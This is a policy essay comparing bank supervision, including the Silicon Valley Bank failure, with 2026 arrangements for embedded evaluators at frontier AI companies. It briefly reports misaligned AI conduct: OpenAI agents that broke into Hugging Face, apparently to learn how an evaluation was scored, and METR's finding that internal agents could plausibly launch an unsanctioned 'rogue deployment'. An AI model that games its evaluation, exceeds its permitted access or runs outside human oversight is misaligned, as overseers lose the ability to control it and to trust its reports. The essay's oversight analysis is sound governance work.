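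The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest banks, according to its 2023 review of how it supervised Silicon Valley Bank. The team meets the bank's managers and reads its internal risk reports throughout the year. At some banks, the team has its own desks in the building. The Federal Reserve also runs horizontal examinations, in which examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

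The results of bank supervision are mostly private. Supervisors grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on areas such as capital, management and liquidity (its ability to find cash when depositors want it). When they find a problem, they send the bank a written finding, which may demand immediate action. If the bank is slow to respond, they can use a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that is usually not published. The next step is a formal order, which is generally public.

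British supervisors can also send in outside experts to review a firm, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses these reviews when something at a firm worries it or needs further analysis. In every case the FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. Either can appoint the expert, but the FCA must approve the firm's choice. In the last quarter of 2025 the FCA commissioned 11 reviews and appointed the expert itself for three of them. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) puts the total cost of three completed reviews at £624,784, which is modest by the standards of AI companies.

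Section 166 partly addresses the concern about auditors whose clients pay them. The expert still has a reason to be lenient, but the regulator chooses the questions, so the firm can't keep the expert away from an awkward subject.

### Keeping what examiners learn secret

US federal regulations (eCFR) define "confidential supervisory information" as nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in the course of supervision, along with anything derived from it. This includes examination reports and supervisory assessments. The regulations also exempt examination material from freedom-of-information requests.

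The restrictions apply to the bank as well as the examiner. Regulators treat examination reports as their own property, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn, and anyone who discloses one without permission risks severe penalties. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes a Federal Reserve order against a former bank employee who had apparently given an examination report to the press.

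Under another rule, a bank that gives its supervisor a legally privileged document, such as advice from its lawyers, keeps the privilege against everyone else. Without that rule, a bank's lawyers would tell it to hand over as little as possible. AI developers have a similar fear that lists of training data they give a regulator could reach copyright owners, and a legislature could offer them similar protection.

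Secrecy makes banks more candid with supervisors and prevents panic. If a supervisor announced that a bank was short of cash, depositors would rush to withdraw their money and might cause the failure the supervisor was trying to prevent.

Confidentiality also has drawbacks. According to an essay in Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, banks could not use examination material to defend themselves against charges of breaking the rules, or show it to a prospective buyer. Even the Treasury Secretary needs a waiver or a special arrangement to see it. The public loses more, because it can't tell whether a supervisor is doing its job until a bank fails.

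An AI regulator would have less reason than a bank supervisor to keep its conclusions secret. An AI developer has no depositors, so a poor safety rating would not bring it down overnight. The rating might hurt the share price, but so does a lot of other information that companies have to publish. The regulator would still need to withhold the evidence behind the rating and any description of a security hole the company had not yet closed, but copying the banking rules in full would hide far more than that.

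### Deference at the New York Fed

A finance professor told a Senate committee that Bill Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had asked him in 2009 to study why the bank's examiners had not done more to prevent the 2008 financial crisis (Beim, 2014).

Beim's report, which was initially confidential, found a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Several people he consulted thought that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." (Regulatory capture is when an industry wins over the officials who are supposed to police it.) Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

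Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* reports that examiners who worked inside banks depended on good relations with the bankers to get information, and often believed that a non-confrontational style helped. If an examiner annoys the managers, they may answer the next question slowly and narrowly. A resident team is useful because of its access to information, and protecting that access gives it a reason to go easy on the bank, even if nobody is corrupt.

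Beim's report mostly shows what staff believed, which is weaker evidence than a count of problems they missed. But the complaint came up again in 2014, when the U.S. Senate held a hearing on the New York Fed after a former examiner's secret recordings became public. The hearing record, *Senate Hearing 113-570*, refers to troubling reports from former employees about examination teams at large banks. Outsiders learned of these complaints only through a confidential study and secret recordings.

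### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of the new money in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed it.

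The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at that point, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's review shows that supervisors knew a lot about the bank's problems but acted slowly.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Repeated weaknesses in risk management | Rated management satisfactory every year |
| February 2021 | SVB had passed $100 billion in assets and now faced stricter standards | Began forming a new team, which grew to 20 people from about eight |
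| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in how SVB managed its liquidity | Issued six findings, but left the liquidity rating alone |
| May 2022 | An ineffective risk-management programme | Issued three findings |
| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as an operational matter |
| August 2022 | Widespread weaknesses | Made the first downgrade since 2017, but still rated liquidity satisfactory |
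| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB failed | Had not delivered a memorandum of understanding after more than seven months of drafting |

The Federal Reserve's list of the 31 findings suggests that examiners can record many problems without focusing on the main danger. The oldest finding dated from June 2019, and 15 had been open for more than 16 months when the bank failed. At least a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. Six were about liquidity and only one was about interest-rate risk, although those two risks destroyed the bank. Examiners noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised them only as advice or verbal remarks until the bank's last few months.

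According to the Federal Reserve's review, officials were slow to act because they kept collecting evidence and waited for everyone to agree. The new team had inherited satisfactory ratings from the old one and found it awkward to contradict them so soon. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Officials in Washington rated the supervision done by the San Francisco Fed, which oversaw SVB, "strong" or "effective" every year.

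Later reviews disagree about how much that pressure was to blame. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) is harder on the staff and mostly does not blame lighter rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, presented a review by the consultancy Starling. It said that staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, according to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. A second instalment put more weight on the division of authority between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks, EconoTimes reports.

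Starling's findings deserve some caution. The first instalment mainly assessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Bowman had already cut the supervision division by about 30%, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused her of rewriting history to justify deregulation. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument, because the Federal Reserve did not release the full report. Some outside experts got early access, and Warren has asked who chose them, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*.

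All the reviews found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but failed to get them fixed in time. Depositors did not know about the 31 findings. The credit union association CCUL noted that the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, published after the bank failed, included more than two dozen confidential documents about the bank.

### The case for supervising AI developers this way

Several writers nevertheless want AI companies supervised like banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills notes that rules for AI can stifle useful innovation or fail to reduce the risks, and thinks supervision may be the best way to manage this problem. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as giving officials the power to gather information and considerable discretion over what to do with it. It acknowledges that supervisors have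 real power, sometimes with little oversight, but argues that they often use it well.

Discretion suits a field that changes too fast for detailed rules. A supervisor can raise a new danger with the company as soon as they discover it, whereas a legislature might take years to respond. But discretion also allowed SVB's supervisors to delay action.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House science office, so people who are otherwise wary of AI regulation have considered the idea. It fits supervision well, since a bank supervisor oversees a bank and does not license each loan. It also avoids some problems with compute thresholds, because a company would still be covered if it reached the frontier with a smaller training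 run or updated one model continually.

The LessWrong post *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills and stresses that a team should watch one company all the time. It argues that finance is a more useful comparison than nuclear power, even though nuclear accidents are the more obvious parallel to AI catastrophes. It considers regulatory capture the main danger. Continuous presence would help most with models used internally and with undeclared training runs. A team that attends planning meetings and talks to engineers has a decent chance of hearing about a second large run.

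Some of this is already happening on a small scale. New York has put its new AI office in the department that supervises its banks, and Anthropic has let in staff from METR, whom it compares to resident bank examiners.

### Where AI developers differ from banks

Bank supervisors have agreed measures to work with. The most important is the capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

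Capital is roughly what the owners stand to lose before depositors do, and risk-weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a government bond. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8%. American law requires supervisors to impose restrictions as a bank's ratio falls below set levels, so they don't first have to prove that the bank is in trouble.

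AI has no equivalent. Training compute is the nearest thing to a standard number, but its link to what a model can do is weakening. Measures of ability are no more reliable, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor who wanted to restrict a developer would have to rely on judgment, which the developer could dispute at length.

Agreed measures can also be falsely reassuring. SVB had the highest possible rating for capital in August 2022, seven months before it failed. Its deposits counted as stable under one common liquidity measure because the measure did not account for how many were uninsured. The lack of agreed measures for AI is therefore a smaller handicap than it looks, although it makes delay easier to excuse.

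The shortage of skilled public staff is a more serious problem. The Federal Reserve had 20 people supervising Silicon Valley Bank, which was much smaller than the biggest American banks. The EU's unit for evaluating every frontier model has 36 people. AI companies can pay far more than governments. The Cato Institute describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks.

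One way round this is to let the industry supply the staff. Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration in the US executive branch in 2026, for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation could hire at industry salaries. Critics expect the industry to capture it, which is a reasonable concern given the New York Fed's experience with examiners on the public payroll. Section 166 looks safer because the official decides what to ask and relies on outsiders only for their expertise.

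There are so few frontier AI developers that a few teams could supervise them all, but the small number would also make comparison harder. Bank supervisors could tell that SVB's 31 findings were a lot because its peers had about ten each. With four or five AI developers, there is hardly a normal level to compare with, and even an average might reveal one company's figures to another. AI supervisors would also depend on very few companies for information and perhaps for future jobs.

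Bank supervision differs from AI oversight most in the kind of secrets examiners see. A bank's loan book is bulky and soon goes out of date, and a rival would get limited benefit from reading it. A new training method may fit in a paragraph and be very valuable to a competitor who hears it once. Banks have some secrets like this, such as merger plans, but AI developers have many more. An examiner who moves to another company will still remember the method, and the law can punish them for passing it on only if someone can trace the leak.

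### What an AI regulator could borrow

Legal authority is the most valuable thing that bank examiners have, because a bank cannot turn them away. They may still become deferential, as Beim described, but they can start challenging the bank again without losing their access. An AI developer that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave or stop inviting the ones who annoy it, and evaluators who know this may become just as deferential.

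The standard returns that banks file would be easy to adapt for AI developers. California already gets regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but each company writes its own. Regulators could instead use one form to ask every developer how many chips it has, what the chips were used for, which large training runs have begun and what records of those runs exist. Officials could then compare companies, but they would first need to define the terms carefully, since honest developers count computing differently.

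The form should come with a duty to answer. Examiners can question a particular person at a bank, and lying to them is a crime. AI regulators would benefit from the same power, because so much of what they want to know about a training run is in engineers' heads and private messages. A company would also find it harder to keep a training run secret if any of fifty employees might have to answer a direct question about it.

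Rotation would need more adjustment to work for AI. Bank supervisors move examiners every few years so that they don't grow too close to one bank. If an AI regulator moved its staff straight from one developer to another, they would carry the first company's ideas to the second. The regulator could assign them other work in between, or keep the staff who see the most sensitive methods apart from those who write the ratings. Either option would require more specialists, who are scarce, and a small agency might manage it only for the few people with the deepest access.

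SVB failed even though its supervisors had all of these powers. The Federal Reserve is now reorganising supervision into five regions and putting one regional leader in charge (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Examination teams must also report every month on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, as Once reports. An AI regulator could go further and set a deadline for fixing each serious problem it finds. If the developer missed the deadline, the regulator would have to restrict the model or publicly explain why the regulator had not done so.

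## What do evaluators placed inside AI companies learn, and what may they tell?

Bank examiners have a legal right to work inside banks. In 2026, several AI companies voluntarily began letting in outside evaluators, on terms that each company negotiated separately. These embedded evaluators have access to a company's internal systems and staff, and can learn about training runs and unreleased models that ordinary testers never see. But the company can usually remove secrets from what the evaluators publish.

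Before that, outside testers often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It says that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

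### How the terms changed during 2026

METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but did not think the agents could have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

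The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements. But they could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the disclosures. This seems a more serious weakness than the redactions, because readers who see four companies named can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

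After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that this was the only outside investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Even so, METR reported in August what nobody could have learned by testing a public model, that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that its main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

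In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also committed Anthropic to stronger independent assessment. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies also promised more generally to work with outside evaluators.

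Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic supplies the six-person team's computers and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto what they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

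OpenAI had meanwhile set out what it wanted from assessors. Its seven principles included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is sensible for a security hole, though less so for a finding that is merely embarrassing. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

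- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, and whether anyone would notice if it tried.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample the run's checkpoints and training records, and choose its own priorities within that run.
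- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.

METR's assignment comes closer than any test of a finished model to examining how a developer trained it. OpenAI may also show assessors source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Many AI safety researchers told the broadcaster NPR that the programme was much weaker than the pledge (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes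 the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

The table below compares the main arrangements. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic (third row) is the most informative so far.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | One month | Best internal models, raw reasoning, information on how staff use AI | An industry-wide report, with no company veto | Non-public facts about itself; it could also withdraw silently |
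| METR on the Hugging Face break-in | Three people, six days | Evidence on seven agreed questions, but no queries to the main model | A public report | Any non-public information |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Its own conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Any non-public information |
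| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Almost everything Anthropic's risk team can use | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
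| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the restriction in the last row prevents it from publishing anything about that model. The public will learn nothing from the part of the pilot where Transluce's access is most unusual. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no regulator is due to receive it under the published terms.

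### What METR found about research at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, a company could develop a new generation of models before a regulator has finished examining the previous one. METR therefore tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October on estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic supplied figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the computing used for each, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026)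 reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

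The main public evidence is Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed other assumptions in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

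Internal access changed this part of the analysis only modestly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku model. The internal models were more useful for judging what kind of change had occurred, because they made a lasting acceleration look more likely. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace.

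METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Dates like these would help a regulator who suspects undeclared training runs, because they show which models exist and how long the company has been using them. But the dates come from the company's own records, so METR might not have learned of a model that Anthropic chose to leave out.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its figure of roughly 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure.

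The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic said publicly with what it wrote privately. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

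The public statement wasn't false, and no test of a model could have shown that it was incomplete. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds that depend on such estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

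### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

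The gap is wide for some kinds of evidence and narrow for others:

| What METR examined | What readers received |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for unreleased models | A trend that includes those models, with alternative estimates |
| Data on training compute | The conclusion that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration |
| About fifteen staff interviews | Selected remarks and a summary of where staff disagreed |
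| The private version of the August risk report | Some of its estimates, including the one just below two |
| Possible bottlenecks that could slow future progress | The conclusion that METR had seen none strong enough to prevent further acceleration, without the analysis |

To predict how quickly models will improve next year, a regulator needs to know whether chips, data or months-long experiments will hold researchers back. METR examined this question, but outsiders can't check its answer.

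Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because detailed evidence of which research methods had sped up would help a rival, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should not want to spread it. That evidence would also be commercially valuable to Anthropic, so withholding it serves both the public interest and the company's.

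That reason is a much stronger justification for hiding the evidence from the public than from a regulator. An official bound by confidentiality rules could read the full assessment without passing it to a competitor. METR's agreement with Anthropic governed a public document, and a regulator could ask for a second version. The European Commission might try to get one through its power to demand documents from developers, though Anthropic could dispute whether that power covers internal research. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Either way, requesting a document that already exists would take much less work than repeating an eleven-week study.

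A second reader would be valuable because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put the evidence together, and other experts might reach a different conclusion from the same figures. At present, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR itself considers this far from ideal.

News coverage also loses some of the precision of evaluators' findings. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)). METR had measured something narrower, the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, and compared it with a period of about a year and a half.

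### How much assurance these arrangements provide

Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that can be used to compare these arrangements. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

At level 1, auditors mostly reach conclusions about a particular system, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information and a broader assessment of risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

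The levels are broad, so assigning the 2026 arrangements to them takes some judgment. The Hugging Face investigation and Transluce's pilot look like level 1. Both give evaluators material that outsiders don't normally see, but the scope is narrow and the company controls most of the evidence. Apollo's four months at OpenAI could reach a higher level, since its team will cover training, testing and internal use. But the team will examine only one kind of risk and depends on OpenAI to select the records.

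METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is the best candidate for level 2. If METR can look up records itself, it doesn't have to rely on staff to choose what it sees. It can also examine the whole company, including models that Anthropic never releases. Its November assessment falls somewhat short of that, because Anthropic answered requests one by one and METR could not test the unreleased models.

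None of these arrangements comes close to level 4. METR had no separate count of Anthropic's chips and no measurements from the data centres, so it could not have ruled out a training run that was missing from the company's records. A resident evaluator might hear about such a run, but a company determined to hide one could keep it to a small team elsewhere. Ruling out a hidden run would take evidence that the company doesn't control.

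Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who asks for less. So far the terms differ from one contract to the next, even among OpenAI's four assessors. Transluce will describe its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should at least help readers compare terms.

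### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees can explain why a company made a choice and describe experiments that nobody wrote up, which documents rarely do. METR's interviews at Anthropic show that these accounts can be useful but also unreliable. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this estimate as very loose evidence. People can work much faster and still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

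OpenAI doesn't let Apollo publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of a project. But if an engineer mentioned a second large training run that appeared in none of the records Apollo can see, Apollo would have no independent evidence of it, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. A bank examiner in the same position could question the managers under oath.

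Employees can also go to the authorities directly. The EU's AI Office has a secure channel for them, and California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who speaks to one has to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

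A dispute at OpenAI shows why those rules matter. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

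The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, OpenAI employees who talk to evaluators now have reason to worry that something they say could get them fired, and they will probably say less.

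A written rule would help both sides. It could list the evaluators staff may speak to, let staff discuss anything within the evaluation's scope, and protect employees who answer in good faith. The company could still punish someone who sent the same information to a competitor. OpenAI's agreements include a protocol for employee discussions, but the part Apollo has described controls what the assessor may publish and includes little about what happens to the employee.

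### Are invited evaluators a real check?

SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* raises doubts that apply to most of these arrangements. The company can revoke access, evaluators have social ties to the people they assess, their teams are small, and they can't enforce anything.

METR has admitted to some of this. Its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it says this affected the design of its spring pilot, including the silent exit option. It did not push back on many redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator would find them especially useful. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

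That comment describes the spring pilot well, but the terms have since improved. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, and Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo can say what it was unable to assess. A company can still refuse to open its records, but the public would learn of the refusal, and a regulator with legal powers could then demand the same records.

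Some evidence also suggests that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, three weeks after the company had announced METR's employee-like access. A deferential evaluator would probably have kept quiet about both, but neither criticism was devastating, so it remains unclear what METR would do with a finding that could stop a major release.

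METR is less financially dependent on the companies it evaluates than an ordinary auditor is on its clients. It is funded by donations, although AI companies also give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is more doubtful. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may do excellent research there, but a regulator should not count its work as independent oversight.

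Team size is a harder constraint. Three people worked on the Hugging Face break-in for six days, a total of 18 working days. METR's assessment at Anthropic took roughly 140, nearly eight times as many, and still produced an estimate that could be off by half. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Small teams can have the expertise, but nobody can repeat an assessment when most of the important evidence is secret. Goyal and colleagues describe the alternative as a large group of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. Embedded evaluators could identify problems for these auditors to study on public or less sensitive models.

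Evaluators who hold secrets also attract hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic and OpenAI now have evaluators work on the company's premises and computers, which keeps most of the secrets off the evaluators' own machines. This may also let the company see what the evaluators are looking at, unless the agreement prevents it.

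Evaluators' lack of enforcement power matters less if someone else has that power. METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, but it could not order the company to act. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but it has few people who know what is happening inside the companies. METR already gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office, though METR's contracts with developers restrict what it can pass on.

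Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the companies, which would combine access with legal authority. Companies could not remove such a team for asking awkward questions, and the Commission would not have to rely on a redacted report. The Commission can already demand employee-level access when it evaluates a model, but a permanent team would also be there between evaluations.

The EU would have difficulty placing its own staff at developers. If it sent a team the size of METR's at Anthropic (six people) to each of four developers, it would need 24 people, equal to two-thirds of the AI Office's current unit for evaluating frontier models. The leading developers also work mainly in the United States, where EU officials would probably need the American government's consent to inspect them. The Commission could instead appoint experienced outside evaluators and require developers to admit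 them as a condition of selling in Europe. It would have to check the evaluators' existing ties to the companies and specify in their terms of appointment that it receives the full report.

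## How do arms inspectors check compliance without learning secrets?

European officials inspecting an American AI company would be foreigners examining technology that the US government may regard as a strategic asset. Arms inspectors have been in that position for decades. They visit uranium plants, chemical works and missile bases whose owners have good reason to hide most of what is there. Governments have devised ways to let inspectors check one fact while seeing little else. Some of these methods have worked well, but others failed to detect serious cheating, and the cleverest have never been part of a treaty.

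### Accounts, seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power plants and laboratories to make bombs. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most detailed study of what AI regulators could learn from this work. Baker wrote it mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, and later led the study that divides AI training into declared and undeclared runs.

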